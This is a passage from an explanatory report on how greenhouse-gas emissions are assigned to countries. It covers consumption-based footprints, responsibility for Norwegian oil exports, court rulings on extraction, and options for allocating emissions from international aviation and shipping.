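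Much of this trade runs in both directions, so the net transfers between groups of countries are smaller. Peters and colleagues found that the net flow from developing to developed countries grew over the period from 0.4 billion tonnes to 1.6 billion in 2008. The increase was larger than the cuts industrialised countries had promised under the Kyoto Protocol. The T20 brief gives the net imports of the G20's advanced economies in 2021 as 1.55 billion tonnes, close to the 2008 figure. The two studies group countries differently, but the comparison suggests that the transfer has not kept growing at its earlier pace.

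*A Modified GHG Intensity Indicator* (2011) cites other early estimates. One attributed 23% of fossil-fuel carbon dioxide to goods consumed outside the country that made them, and another attributed a third of China's emissions to goods for export. For Britain, an early MRIO model found that net emissions in imports rose from 4.3% of producer emissions in 1992 to a high of 20% in 2002. Those figures cover only carbon dioxide. For all greenhouse gases, Britain's 2023 footprint was about 46% above the residence total.

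The best-known annual data now come from the Global Carbon Project, an international research network. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide for the year, 0.4% less than in 2025. The project also publishes consumption-based figures for individual countries. Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions* (2026) explains that these figures include carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry but not from deforestation, and that international aviation and shipping appear only in the global total. The British figures should therefore differ from Defra's footprint, which also counts other greenhouse gases and the flights and shipping that UK residents use.

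*A Modified GHG Intensity Indicator* objected in 2011 that consumption accounts could not cover every country. The gap now has little effect on the world total, because the countries without good enough trade data account for only about 3% of global emissions, according to Our World in Data. But it is still a serious problem for those countries, which have no consumption figure.

Trade now accounts for more than a fifth of global emissions of all greenhouse gases combined, Stone reports in the BusinessGreen article *Study*. The estimate comes from a tracker by the European Climate Foundation and Matière, which also found that emissions linked to trade had grown faster than the world total since 1995.

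### How far the databases agree

Several groups of researchers have built MRIO databases, and Owen lists six main ones. If they gave very different footprints for the same country, a government would have little reason to rely on any of them.

An error in one country's emissions data changes the world total and the footprint of every country that buys from it. Suppose B's emission intensity in the example is really 2.2 instead of 2. B's territorial emissions rise to 220 tonnes, A's footprint rises from 165 to 177, and B's rises from 85 to 93. An error in the trade data can shift emissions from one country's footprint to another's without changing the total. If the emissions are right but statisticians record 5 units that A's residents bought from B as purchases by B's own residents, A's footprint falls to about 151 tonnes and B's rises to about 99, while the total stays at 250.

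In 2014 Owen and colleagues compared three databases, Eora, GTAP and WIOD, by splitting the differences between each pair into the parts due to emissions, supply chains and final demand. In the same year Moran and Wood compared Eora, WIOD, EXIOBASE and OpenEU. They found that when all four used the same emissions data, the four databases' footprints for most major economies differed by less than 10%.

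In *Estimating the Uncertainty of the Greenhouse Gas Emission Accounts in Global Multi-Regional Input–Output Analysis*, Schulte and colleagues (2024) also treat emissions data as the main source of divergence between databases. They calculated how the published uncertainties of national inventories for 2015 would carry through into emissions by industry and then into footprints. The relative uncertainty was about 4% for a typical country's carbon dioxide, but close to 100% for a typical single sector.

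An inventory and an input-output table sort emissions differently. An inventory can report all the diesel that lorries and vans burn under road transport. An input-output table divides that diesel among the hauliers, farmers and shops that burned it, so its compilers have to estimate the split. An error in the estimate moves emissions from one industry to another without changing the national total. Schulte and colleagues found that uncertainty also tends to shrink between the industry accounts and the final footprints, because errors along a supply chain partly cancel.

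Models that agree on national totals can therefore still differ on sectors or on trade between two countries. In the Leeds model, ONS data determine how much British industries import, while FIGARO or EXIOBASE determines where the imports come from. The estimate of 404 million tonnes for all imports in 2022 is likely to be more reliable than the 85 million for imports from China, and a figure for Chinese electronics alone would be less reliable still.

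Owen compared the Leeds estimates of Britain's total footprint with those from four global databases. The Leeds estimates were slightly lower than the others before 2007. After 2007 they were very close to Eora and to a newer version of EXIOBASE (3.9.6), neither of which the Leeds model uses. Owen presents this as important evidence of accuracy. It is reasonable evidence, but the databases are not entirely independent, since they all start from national statistics that may contain the same mistakes.

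The pandemic exposed a larger problem with the Leeds model. The older version of EXIOBASE it used contained projections for 2020 to 2022 rather than observed data, and these did not show the known fall in global emissions. Leeds obtained funding to test alternatives and replaced EXIOBASE's trade data with FIGARO's, based on ONS's advice and its own findings, which Kilian and colleagues are due to publish in 2026. Owen says that FIGARO is the only database with real data for 2023 and that Eurostat is likely to maintain it, whereas university models often depend on research grants.

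The switch changed past results too. The 2025 edition put the footprint for 2022 at 740 million tonnes and the 2007 peak at 977 million. The 2026 edition raises the peak to 984 million and implies about 728 million for 2022. Territorial figures are also revised, and DESNZ recalculated every year back to 1990 in its latest release. But a footprint can change because of a decision about foreign data unrelated to Britain's emissions.

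Earlier research for Defra estimated a standard error of 3.3% to 5.5% for Britain's carbon dioxide footprint in any one year between 1992 and 2004. The UK government says better methods and data have since reduced the errors. Even at 5.5%, a 95% range around the 2023 figure would be about 75 million tonnes either way, far less than the 315 million tonne gap between that figure and the territorial total. The 4% fall between 2022 and 2023 is much smaller than that gap and deserves more caution. Errors that repeat every year would partly cancel when years are compared, though, so the trend may be more reliable than the level.

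### Official statistics without an obligation

Britain publishes its carbon footprint as an official statistic but does not use it to judge whether it has met its carbon budgets. The territorial figures have a higher status, as accredited official statistics, and the UK government warns that estimates of emissions in imports are less robust than estimates of domestic emissions. The legally binding five-year carbon budgets use the territorial account, adjusted for international emissions trading, so they exclude the emissions from producing Britain's imports. According to DESNZ, Britain finished the 2018–2022 budget 391 million tonnes, or 15%, below its limit.

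France, Denmark and Sweden also publish official consumption accounts. Sweden came closest to setting a binding target based on one. In 2022 a cross-party parliamentary committee proposed a national target for the emissions caused by Swedish consumption, which would have been the first of its kind, but the government that took office that autumn did not turn the proposal into law.

The EU has good data from Eurostat's FIGARO, but its main climate laws use the territorial rule. *Beyond the Border* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP), argues that the European Climate Law and the EU's emissions trading system leave out a growing share of emissions in imported goods. It regards the EU's post-2030 climate framework as "structurally incomplete" without consumption-based indicators, and recommends adding them along with targets that complement the territorial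 ones. The EU's charge on some imported goods covers a small part of these emissions.

No international agreement requires countries to report their consumption emissions. Owen says binding agreements may focus on territorial emissions because of national sovereignty. Britain has no authority over foreign power stations, so whether it met a treaty limit on its footprint would depend partly on other countries' energy policies. If China burned more coal, for example, Britain could miss its target while consuming the same goods.

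Consumption-based figures also take longer to appear. The provisional territorial figure for 2025 came out in April 2026, when the newest footprint was for 2023. A government trying to stay within a consumption limit would learn whether it had succeeded two or three years later, and the next revision of the model could change the answer. Whether consumers ought to be responsible for these emissions is a separate question, and Norway's oil exports make it harder, because the country that sells the fuel could also be held responsible.

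## Norwegian oil: producer, consumer, extraction-based and shared responsibility

Norway's territorial emissions were 44.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, 14% below their 1990 level, according to Statistics Norway's *Emissions to air* (2026). Oil and gas extraction accounted for 10.9 million tonnes of that, a third more than in 1990. Most of the extraction emissions come from fuel that platforms and onshore plants burn to pump and process the oil and gas. When another country burns the exported oil and gas, the emissions appear in that country's inventory.

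Burning Norway's exported oil and gas releases far more carbon dioxide than Norway emits within its borders. Silseth (2026), in *Norway's Energy Policy Dilemmas and Debates*, puts Norwegian oil output at 1.8 million barrels a day and gas output at 119.8 billion cubic metres in 2025, almost all of it for export. At about 420 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel and 2 kilograms per cubic metre, burning a year's output would release roughly 515 million tonnes, nearly 12 times Norway's territorial total. This slightly overstates the emissions from exports, because Norwegians burn some of the oil themselves and some of it becomes plastic. Climate Action Tracker's *Norway*, which rates the country's climate policies, estimates that emissions from exported fuel are more than ten times domestic emissions, but leaves them out of the rating.

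According to *The contested political economy of Norway's oil and gas industry*, petroleum exports make up 18% of Norway's GDP and 42% of the value of its total exports.

### One barrel, three countries

Suppose a glassworks in Turkey buys a barrel of Norwegian oil, burns it to make bottles and sells them to households in Germany. Norwegian production emitted 7.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel of oil equivalent in 2023, according to the *Climate and environmental report 2024* (2024) from Offshore Norge, the industry's trade association. Burning the barrel releases about 420 kilograms, based on the IPCC's default values for crude oil. The total to divide between the three countries is about 427 kilograms, excluding refining and transport.

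Some of the rules also depend on prices, so this example uses invented ones. The Norwegian company sells the barrel for $70, all of which goes to wages, profits and taxes in Norway. The glassworks sells the bottles for $100, so it adds $30 of value in Turkey.

Under **producer responsibility**, the country where a business burns the fuel is responsible for the emissions, so Norway is assigned 7 kilograms and Turkey 420. The "producer" is the glassworks that makes the bottles, not the oil company. The argument for this is that the glassworks chose its furnace and fuel, and Turkey can regulate both. This treats the territorial rule as a moral principle, which T20 Brasil equates with "polluter pays".

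Under the consumer principle, Germany is responsible for all 427 kilograms, because nobody would have made the bottles without buyers for them. This is the consumption-based rule stated as a moral principle.

Extraction-based accounting assigns all 427 kilograms to Norway, because the carbon came out of its seabed. Converting a territorial account to an extraction-based one means subtracting the emissions from burning imported fuel and adding those from burning exported fuel abroad. In *The supply chain of CO2 emissions*, Davis, Peters and Caldeira (2011) calculated extraction, production and consumption accounts. They found that 10.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 37% of the world total, came from fuels that had crossed a border before being burned. Emissions embodied in traded goods were smaller, at 6.4 billion tonnes or 23%. In *A synthesis of carbon in international trade*, Peters,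 Davis and Andrew (2012) also found 37% for fuels, using data for 2004, but Peters and Davis had both worked on the earlier paper.

Davis and colleagues argue for regulating extraction mostly on practical grounds. Relatively few companies extract and refine fuel, and they work in relatively few places, so a carbon price at the wellhead, mine mouth or refinery could be cheaper to run and harder to escape than one on factories or shoppers. Mongabay's *New study price carbon at the point of fossil fuel extraction* (2011) reports their finding that fuels from the Middle East and seven countries, including Norway, accounted for 67% of emissions. The researchers also point out that a carbon price raises revenue, so governments all along the supply chain would want to be the ones to charge it.

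**Income-based accounting.** Marques and colleagues (2012), in *Income-based environmental responsibility*, assign emissions to the countries that earned income by making them possible. In a single supply chain, they divide the emissions at each stage among countries in proportion to the income each has earned up to that stage. When the glassworks burns the oil, Norway has earned $70 of the $100 and Turkey $30. Norway is therefore responsible for 70% of the 420 kilograms plus its own 7, a total of 301 kilograms, and Turkey is responsible for 126.

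For a whole economy the calculation is the input-output method run in the opposite direction, from sellers to their customers. Let B be a matrix showing the fraction of each industry's output that each other industry buys, and f the emissions per unit of output. The emissions that one unit of income enables are then

m = (I − B)⁻¹f

and a country's total is the sum, over its industries, of each industry's value added multiplied by its m. In the two-country trade example used earlier, A has 80 tonnes and B has 170. A had 50 tonnes under the territorial rule and 165 under the consumption rule.

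**Shared responsibility.** Gallego and Lenzen (2005) proposed that each business in a supply chain keep part of the responsibility for its own emissions and for those passed on by its suppliers, and pass the rest to its customer. The final buyer takes whatever is left. The total stays the same, but someone has to decide how much each business keeps.

An equal split is simple, but it makes each country's share depend on how companies organise themselves. Turkey and Germany would each take 210 of the glassworks' 420 kilograms. If the glassworks then split into a furnace company and a packing company, the furnace company would take 210, the packing company 105 and Germany 105, although nothing about the bottles had changed.

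Lenzen and colleagues (2007) solved this by tying the share to value added:

share kept = value added ÷ (output − sales within the same industry)

The glassworks adds $30 of a $100 product's value, so it keeps 30% of the 420 kilograms, or 126, and Germany takes 294. If the glassworks splits into two companies that add $15 each, the furnace company sells its bottles for $85 and passes on 70/85 of the emissions. The packer passes on 85/100 of those, so Germany still takes 294 kilograms.

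| Rule | Norway | Turkey | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer pays | 7 | 420 | 0 |
| Consumer pays | 0 | 0 | 427 |
| Extraction-based | 427 | 0 | 0 |
| Income-based | 301 | 126 | 0 |
| Shared, by value added | 7 | 126 | 294 |

The figures are kilograms of carbon dioxide, and each row adds up to 427. Norway's share under the last rule is only 7 kilograms because responsibility moves from the emitter towards the final buyer and never back to the fuel supplier. Rodrigues and colleagues (2006) proposed an indicator that covers both directions by averaging the consumption-based and income-based accounts. It would give Norway about 150 kilograms, Turkey 63 and Germany 214.

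### Who benefits, who has control and who could have acted differently

Norway and Turkey earn money from the barrel and German households get their bottles, so the benefit argument supports income-based and consumption-based accounts about equally. Income-based shares also change with the oil price. If the barrel cost $100 and the glassworks still added $30, Norway's share would rise from 301 to about 330 kilograms without any change in emissions.

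Control is more divided. Turkey's power over its own territory favours the producer rule, while Germany can only tax the bottles. Norway has taxed carbon from its offshore industry since 1991, according to Climate Action Tracker, but that tax covers only the 7 kilograms, and Norway has almost no control over how efficiently the Turkish furnace uses the oil. However, it issues the licences required to pump the oil, so it has complete control over whether this barrel is for sale.

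Oil producers often reply that leaving the oil in the ground would make little difference because someone else would supply it. One example is a Wood Mackenzie study commissioned by the Norwegian producer Aker BP and reported in Hydrocarbon Engineering. Norwegian officials now distinguish between gross and net emissions. In a report for ConocoPhillips, the consultancy DNV (2025) explains that gross emissions are those from producing, transporting, processing and burning the oil, with everything else in the energy market held constant. Net emissions are the estimated change in the world total once other suppliers and buyers have responded.

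Producers are partly right that other suppliers would replace their oil. The UN Environment Programme's 2019 *Production Gap Report* cited studies estimating that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run. On those figures, leaving a Norwegian barrel in the ground would avoid 84 to 252 of the 420 kilograms of CO2 released by burning it.

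But consumers can make the same argument. If German households stopped buying the bottles, the price of oil would fall slightly and other buyers would burn some of the oil. In a simple model of a competitive market, the cut in consumption from withholding a barrel of supply and the cut from withdrawing a barrel of demand add up to one barrel. If the first is 0.2 to 0.6 barrels, the second is 0.8 to 0.4. Neither Norway nor Germany could have prevented all 420 kilograms alone, and I think that is a better argument for sharing responsibility than for excusing either country.

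The rules also reward different decisions. Under the producer rule, Turkey gains from a more efficient furnace, but just as much if the glassworks moves abroad. The consumer rule encourages Germany to buy fewer bottles or to buy them from a cleaner factory. An extraction account gives Norway a reason to pump less, but gives Germany and Turkey no credit for using less oil. Under the income rule, Norway does better by selling to customers who emit little per dollar, which might mean a chemical plant instead of a glassworks.

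Extraction accounts are probably the easiest to measure, because governments already count barrels to tax them and the carbon in a barrel is fairly predictable. In *Global Combustion CO2 Accounting Neglects the Origin of Traded Fossil Fuels*, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) traced the fuels that 150 countries and regions burned in 2020 back to where they were extracted. They did this to make territorial inventories more accurate, since many countries apply their own emission factors to imported fuel. Using the origin's factors raised the world total by 339 million tonnes, or 1.0%. Coal accounted for 90% of the difference, and oil for much less because its emission factors vary less between countries.

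### Credit for cleaner exports

A consumption account subtracts all the emissions behind a country's exports. Suppose the Turkish glassworks installs a better furnace and halves its emissions to 210 kilograms. The bottles add nothing to Turkey's consumption-based total before or after the change, and the whole saving appears in Germany's account. A government with a consumption target would have little reason to clean up its export industries.

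Kander and colleagues (2015), in *National greenhouse-gas accounting for effective climate policy on international trade*, proposed a technology-adjusted consumption account to deal with this objection. It still adds the emissions embodied in imports. For exports, however, it subtracts what the goods would have emitted at the world-average intensity for that industry, instead of what the exporter actually emitted:

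adjusted total = production − exports at world-average intensity + imports

If the average glassworks releases 420 kilograms making the same bottles, Turkey now records 210 − 420 = −210 kilograms, a credit for being cleaner than average. A country whose glassworks released 600 kilograms would record 600 − 420 = 180 kilograms, which an ordinary consumption account would have assigned to the customer's country.

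The world total still balances if the average covers all exports of the same product. Turkey's new furnace lowers that average slightly, so every other exporter subtracts a little less. The adjustment rewards countries for being cleaner than their competitors, so a country can lose some of its credit when others improve. Like the input-output method, it also relies on prices, so a factory selling expensive bottles gets a larger deduction than one selling cheap ones.

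The adjustment matters less for Norwegian oil, because it concerns how cleanly a country makes its exports. Norwegian platforms could earn a credit if they emit less per barrel than others do, but the credit would be a few kilograms, and the 420 kilograms released when the oil is burned would still be attributed to the customers.

### Moral responsibility for emissions

Philosophers have usually defended a method of emissions accounting by asking which one best fits a principle for sharing the costs of climate policy. Düvel and García-Portela (2026), in *Fairness in Emissions Accounting*, think this is the wrong way round. They compare emissions accounting to friends splitting a restaurant bill. If the highest earner pays, or whoever enjoyed the meal most, nobody needs to work out who ordered what. Similarly, they argue, counting emissions only makes sense for people who already believe that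 duties should depend on contributions to the problem.

This is a fair objection to arguments that start from ability to pay. It also weakens the benefit argument for income-based accounts, because a treaty based only on benefit could charge Norway according to its oil revenue without counting any carbon.

Düvel and García-Portela argue that causation alone can't settle the choice, because the factory and its customers both cause the emissions. They add two conditions for moral responsibility. The knowledge condition requires that the emitter had the opportunity to know about the harm. Many philosophers excuse emissions before 1990, when the first IPCC report appeared, although Düvel and García-Portela note that ExxonMobil had good scientific information in the 1970s and 1980s. The avoidance condition requires that the emitter had an alternative. It excuses subsistence emissions, such as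 those from cooking in a poor household, but not luxury emissions, such as those from a cruise.

Both conditions tend to hold more often in rich countries, whose people are generally better informed about climate change and can cut emissions further without hardship. Consumption accounts assign more emissions to rich countries than production accounts do, so Düvel and García-Portela conclude that they track moral responsibility better. This "moderate defense", as they call it, assumes that climate agreements will keep working through emission targets and that the link between wealth and consumption holds for most countries. To the objection that some rich people live in poor countries, they reply that governments can tax those people more heavily.

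The paper compares only production and consumption accounts, and leaves open how its argument applies to the others. For a barrel of Norwegian oil, Norway seems to meet both conditions, as Germany does. The Norwegian government has known for decades what happens to its oil, and it is rich enough to sell less of it. But an extraction account would treat a poor oil exporter the same way, even though that country might need the revenue for hospitals. A count of barrels can't separate these two cases, as an account of moral responsibility would have to.

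### What courts have decided about extraction

Courts have begun to require governments to consider the emissions from burning extracted fuel, without changing which country counts them in its inventory. In January 2024 the Oslo District Court invalidated the permits for three offshore fields because the authorities had not assessed those emissions.

In June 2024, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* that the council had acted unlawfully when it allowed a company to expand an oil site at Horse Hill and produce oil there for 25 years. The company's environmental impact assessment, which the law requires before a council can approve such a project, covered only the greenhouse gases released at the site. The court held by three votes to two that the emissions from burning the oil were also effects of the project, so they had to be assessed before the council could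 grant permission.

Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, relied on the agreed fact that the oil would be refined and inevitably burned. He found nothing in the legislation that limited a project's effects to those near the site. He distinguished oil from a material like steel, which can go into so many products that nobody could meaningfully estimate the later emissions. Lord Sales, dissenting, argued that downstream emissions were a matter for national policy, not for a local council's assessment of one project.

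The ruling still allows a council to approve an oil well once it has considered the well's full emissions, and it does not change Britain's inventory.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous but non-binding advisory opinion on climate change, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The court held that customary international law and the climate treaties both require states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including by regulating private companies in their jurisdiction. A state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate from emissions "may constitute an internationally wrongful act", and the court's examples included fossil fuel production, fossil fuel consumption, exploration licences and subsidies. The wrongful act would be the state's breach of duty, not the emissions themselves.

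Climate Action Tracker reads the court's opinion to mean that expanding offshore production could be unlawful. It could be, but only if someone showed that the state had failed in its duty of due diligence. The court listed production and consumption together and gave no formula for dividing responsibility for emissions between the country that sold the fuel and the country that burned it.

In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a challenge to Norway's oil exploration in the Barents Sea. According to Climate Action Tracker, the court also affirmed that Norway must assess the global effect of the emissions when it awards new licences. In *Høringsnotat forslag til utredningsprogram forbrenningsutslipp*, Norway's energy ministry set out its plan for a general study of combustion emissions that companies could use in their applications. Operators now commission estimates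 for individual projects, such as DNV's *Klimagassutslipp fra Statfjord og Cook i Talisker området* (2026), which discusses both gross and net emissions. Norway's climate targets still cover only emissions on its own territory.

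## Fuel for international flights and ships: eight options and no agreement

When a Turkish factory burns Norwegian oil, the emissions go into Turkey's inventory. If an airline burns the same oil as jet fuel over the Atlantic, the territorial rule assigns the emissions to no country, because the high seas and the air above them belong to no state. The same applies to ships outside coastal waters. *National allocation of international aviation and marine CO2-emissions* (van Velzen and Wit, 2000) estimated that aircraft on international flights released 53% of their carbon dioxide above seas and oceans in 1992.

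Governments could have counted the other 47% by airspace, but they listed all bunker fuel (fuel sold for international flights and voyages) on a separate line outside the national total. *Aviation and maritime transport in a post 2012 climate policy regime* (Faber, Boon and colleagues, 2006) puts international aviation at about 1.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 and shipping at between 1.8% and 3.5%. The wide range for shipping shows how poorly its emissions had been measured.

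### The nationality of a ship

In 1995 the climate convention's scientific committee, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), asked the secretariat for a paper on how to assign emissions from international flights and ships. The secretariat responded in the same note that covered traded electricity (UNFCCC, 1996), which described a world fleet of about 82,000 vessels with "complex relationships". A ship may belong to a company in one country that is itself owned by companies in others. The owner can register the ship in a second country, hire a management firm in a third to run it, and find the crew through an agency in a fourth, which may recruit sailors from several more. The customer who charters the ship can be in yet another country, and may charter it on to others.

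Many owners register their ships under a "flag of convenience", in a country they have little other connection with, usually because its fees, taxes or labour rules suit them. In 1995 Panama and Liberia had 28.5% of the world's cargo tonnage on their registers, but neither appears in the secretariat's list of the main shipowning countries. Greek owners had the largest share, 14.8%, but ships under the Greek flag made up only 7.2%.

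Airlines were simpler, since only 150 to 200 of them flew internationally and most had a strong connection with one country. The secretariat expected privatisation and mergers to weaken that connection, and noted that many aircraft were already registered in one country and leased for use in another.

### Eight ways to assign one flight

The note sets out eight options, and a hypothetical flight illustrates how much they differ. A Singaporean airline flies from Singapore to Amsterdam and burns 80 tonnes of kerosene bought in Singapore. At 3.155 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of fuel, the flight releases 252 tonnes. The aircraft is leased and has an Irish registration. Half the passengers are Australians who changed planes in Singapore on their way from Sydney to Amsterdam, and the other half are Dutch tourists going home from Singapore. The flight carries no freight.

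| Rule | Who is assigned the 252 tonnes | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| No allocation | No country | World total of bunker fuel |
| In proportion to national emissions | Every country (about 2 tonnes for the Netherlands) | National inventories and the world total |
| Where the fuel is sold | Singapore | Fuel sales |
| Nationality of carrier, registration or operator | Singapore, or Ireland if registration decides | Fuel used by each airline or aircraft |
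| Route of the aircraft or ship | Singapore 126, Netherlands 126 | Fuel used on each journey |
| Route of passengers or cargo | Netherlands 126, Australia 63, Singapore 63 | Start and end of each passenger's trip, matched to fuel |
| Origin of passengers or owner of cargo | Australia 126, Netherlands 126 | Home country of each passenger, matched to fuel |
| National airspace or waters | The countries under the route, and nobody for the part over the sea | Flight path and the fuel burned along it |

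Where journeys have two ends, the table splits the emissions equally, which the secretariat suggested as one possibility.

Leaving the emissions unassigned was already the practice in 1996. This option covers every tonne, but no government has to reduce any of them. The secretariat pointed out that members would still have to decide who was finally responsible, since the UN's aviation agency is not a party to the convention and cannot take on a country's obligations. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* reports that countries generally had trouble separating domestic from international fuel. Any domestic fuel that a country reports as international by mistake is left out of its national total.

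Sharing the emissions in proportion to national totals would need almost no new data and would add about the same percentage to every participating country's account. Airlines and shipping companies could not avoid it by changing their routes. But a country that halved its flights would barely reduce its share, and landlocked countries would be assigned shipping emissions. In van Velzen and Wit's figures, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg together are assigned about 2 million tonnes from shipping in 1990, although they sold no marine fuel.

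Counting fuel where it is sold is the rule inventories already use for cars and lorries. The statistics exist, and a country that added all its sales to its total would no longer need to separate domestic from international fuel. But operators can buy their fuel elsewhere. Airlines call this tankering: an aircraft takes on extra fuel at an airport where it is cheap and uses it on the next flight. Carrying the extra weight burns more fuel, so the practice makes sense mainly on short flights. Ships have much more freedom because they can refuel at any convenient port along the way. Fuel can be more than half of a ship's operating costs, so a small price difference matters, and the secretariat doubted that one country's tax would work.

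Treaties also make jet fuel difficult to tax. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which governs international aviation, forbids states to tax the fuel already on board an arriving aircraft. According to Transport & Environment's *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol* (2009), governments later extended this into a general exemption for international flights and wrote it into many bilateral agreements. A country could therefore be assigned the emissions without being able to tax the fuel, which is the usual way to reduce them.

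Assigning emissions by the nationality of the carrier uses records that airlines already keep, and a government can legally set standards for its own airlines wherever they fly. The Danish agency worried that airlines might respond by moving to a country without an emission target. For ships, the secretariat considered the flag state, the operator and the nationality of the shipping company separately. Flag states already receive some data, because international rules require ships to log their fuel deliveries, but they often have little to do with how the ships operate. Data on operators would be harder to collect. Only the nationality of the shipping company seemed to give a government any influence over emissions, and the secretariat expected even that to be limited. Greek and Norwegian companies mostly carry cargo between other countries, so their governments would be responsible for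 emissions from trade that hardly touched their ports.

The route of the aircraft or ship is a more natural basis for a government that controls a port or an airport. Air traffic authorities such as Eurocontrol hold reliable flight records, from which statisticians can calculate fuel use. The calculation is harder for ships that make many short stops. Distance alone is also a poor guide to a ship's fuel use, because a 25% increase in speed can double consumption. An operator can shorten the part of a voyage that counts by adding a stop at a foreign port just before the destination. The EU has had to deal with that problem since it began charging ships for their emissions.

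Tracking passengers and cargo instead of vehicles would make such a stop pointless, provided the records covered the whole trip. In 1996, nobody had a system for collecting those records. Airlines would also have to agree on how to divide an aircraft's fuel between passengers and freight. Even then, a traveller who bought two separate tickets would appear to have made two trips.

The Danish agency thought that assigning emissions to the home country of the passenger or cargo owner came closest to making the polluter pay, because that is the person who wanted the journey. It was also among the most demanding options. Airlines may know where their customers come from, but they rarely publish it, and requiring them to could face legal or commercial obstacles. Cargo can change owners during a voyage, which would allow a trader to choose which country its emissions are assigned to.

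The last option applies the territorial rule to each country's airspace and waters. The secretariat called it unfeasible because it does not cover the high seas.

In December 1996 SBSTA kept five of the eight options for further work: no allocation, fuel sales, nationality of the carrier, route of the vessel, and route of passengers or cargo. It dropped allocation in proportion to national emissions, the origin of passengers or owner of cargo, and national airspace or waters. Data were evidently not the only consideration, because SBSTA kept both route options, which the secretariat had marked as less practical, and dropped proportional allocation, which was one of the easiest to calculate.

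### What the rules would do to the Netherlands and Singapore

The Dutch Civil Aviation Authority commissioned van Velzen and Wit to calculate the emissions each option would assign to 23 countries: the EU's 15 members at the time, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Norway, Switzerland, Brazil and the former Soviet Union. They used a computer model of world aviation that combined the number of flights on each of about 19,000 city-to-city routes with the fuel use of the aircraft. The calculated total for international flights in 1992 was 243 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

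| Rule (aviation only) | Netherlands | Spain | Former Soviet Union | United States | Outside the 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emissions | 1.9 | 2.6 | 36.3 | 56.8 | 87.5 |
| Fuel sales | 5.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 44.2 | 88.1 |
| Nationality of airline | 7.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 52.9 | 71.9 |
| Route of aircraft | 5.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 44.5 | 87.6 |
| Route of passengers or cargo | 5.9 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 45.8 | 87.6 |
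| Origin of passengers or owner of cargo | 3.3 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 62.7 | 43.0 |
| National airspace | 0.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 47.7 |

The figures are in millions of tonnes, and the airspace row leaves 128 million tonnes unassigned. Fuel sales and the two route options give nearly the same results, partly because of how van Velzen and Wit calculated them. They assumed that every aircraft buys its fuel where it takes off, which leaves out tankering. They also treated each flight as a separate trip, so someone changing planes in Amsterdam counts as arriving in the Netherlands and leaving again. Counting whole trips would probably have given the Netherlands less.

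Two other rows use substitutes for missing data. The study divided emissions between airlines by weight carried and distance flown, and used national income in place of passengers' home countries. Van Velzen and Wit admit that national income is a crude substitute. It gives Japan 37 million tonnes, more than double the figure of about 18 million under the fuel and route rules, and it isn't clear how much of that is due to Japanese travel and how much to Japanese wealth.

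Allocating emissions by the airline's nationality lowers the totals for holiday destinations such as Spain and Greece, where foreign charter companies bring many of the tourists. It raises the total for the Netherlands, whose airlines carry a lot of traffic that neither starts nor ends there. Countries outside the 23, most of which were developing countries, also get lower totals under the nationality rule, and their assigned emissions fall by half when allocation is based on national income. The Danish agency considered this the fairer result, since much of the fuel that airlines buy in poorer countries serves travellers from richer ones.

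van Velzen and Wit checked their model against official statistics on fuel sales. For the 23 countries together the statistics gave 153 million tonnes and the model 155 million, which they took as a sign that the total was fairly reliable. The match is weaker than it looks. For the former Soviet Union the statistics gave 41 million tonnes and the model 2 million, while for the United States they gave about 20 million and the model 44 million. Without those two, the statistics come to 92 million and the model to 109 million. Large errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. In 1996 the secretariat had put international aviation at 435 million tonnes, which is more than the model's figure for all flights, including domestic ones.

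For shipping, the study calculated shares only by national emissions and by fuel sales, and the choice between them matters far more to the Netherlands here. The Dutch share of 366 million tonnes is 2.9 million by national emissions and 33.2 million by fuel sales, the latter equal to a fifth of the country's domestic emissions. The difference is due to the large refineries near its ports and shipping routes. Belgium's share rises from 2.0 to 12.5 million tonnes.

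Singapore is not among the 23 countries, but UNFCCC gives enough data for a rough estimate. In 1993 Singapore sold 10.4% of the world's marine fuel oil and 4.4% of its marine gas oil, compared with 12.3% and 9.8% for the Netherlands. If four-fifths of the marine fuel sold worldwide was fuel oil, Singapore sold a little over three-quarters as much fuel as the Netherlands, which would have emitted about 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The table compares this with a rough calculation for the nationality options, which divides the 366 million tonnes among countries by their share of the world's cargo tonnage.

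| Rule (shipping only) | Netherlands | Singapore | Greece | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emissions | 2.9 | under 1 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Fuel sales | 33.2 | about 26 | 7.7 | 88.1 |
| Country of registration | under 5 | about 11 | about 26 | about 8 |
| Country of ownership | under 4 | about 5 | about 54 | about 32 |

The last two rows assume that every tonne of shipping capacity burns the same amount of fuel, so they show only the order of magnitude. Under the same assumption, allocation by country of registration would give Panama 55 million tonnes, although its residents do not own most of the ships registered there.

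The choice of rule matters less to Singapore for aviation. Airlines registered there took on 2.20 million tonnes of fuel around the world in 1993, and all airlines took on 1.87 million tonnes in Singapore. Singapore would therefore be assigned 6.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide under the nationality rule and 5.9 million under the fuel rule. The United Arab Emirates, whose own airlines were still small, would have been assigned 0.9 million under the nationality rule and 4.4 million under the fuel rule.

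Some of the countries with the largest shares, including Singapore, Liberia and Cyprus, had not joined the convention in 1996. A registration rule that bound only the convention's members would not have covered the 13.5% of tonnage under the Liberian flag. A fuel rule would not have covered a tenth of the world's marine fuel oil until Singapore joined.

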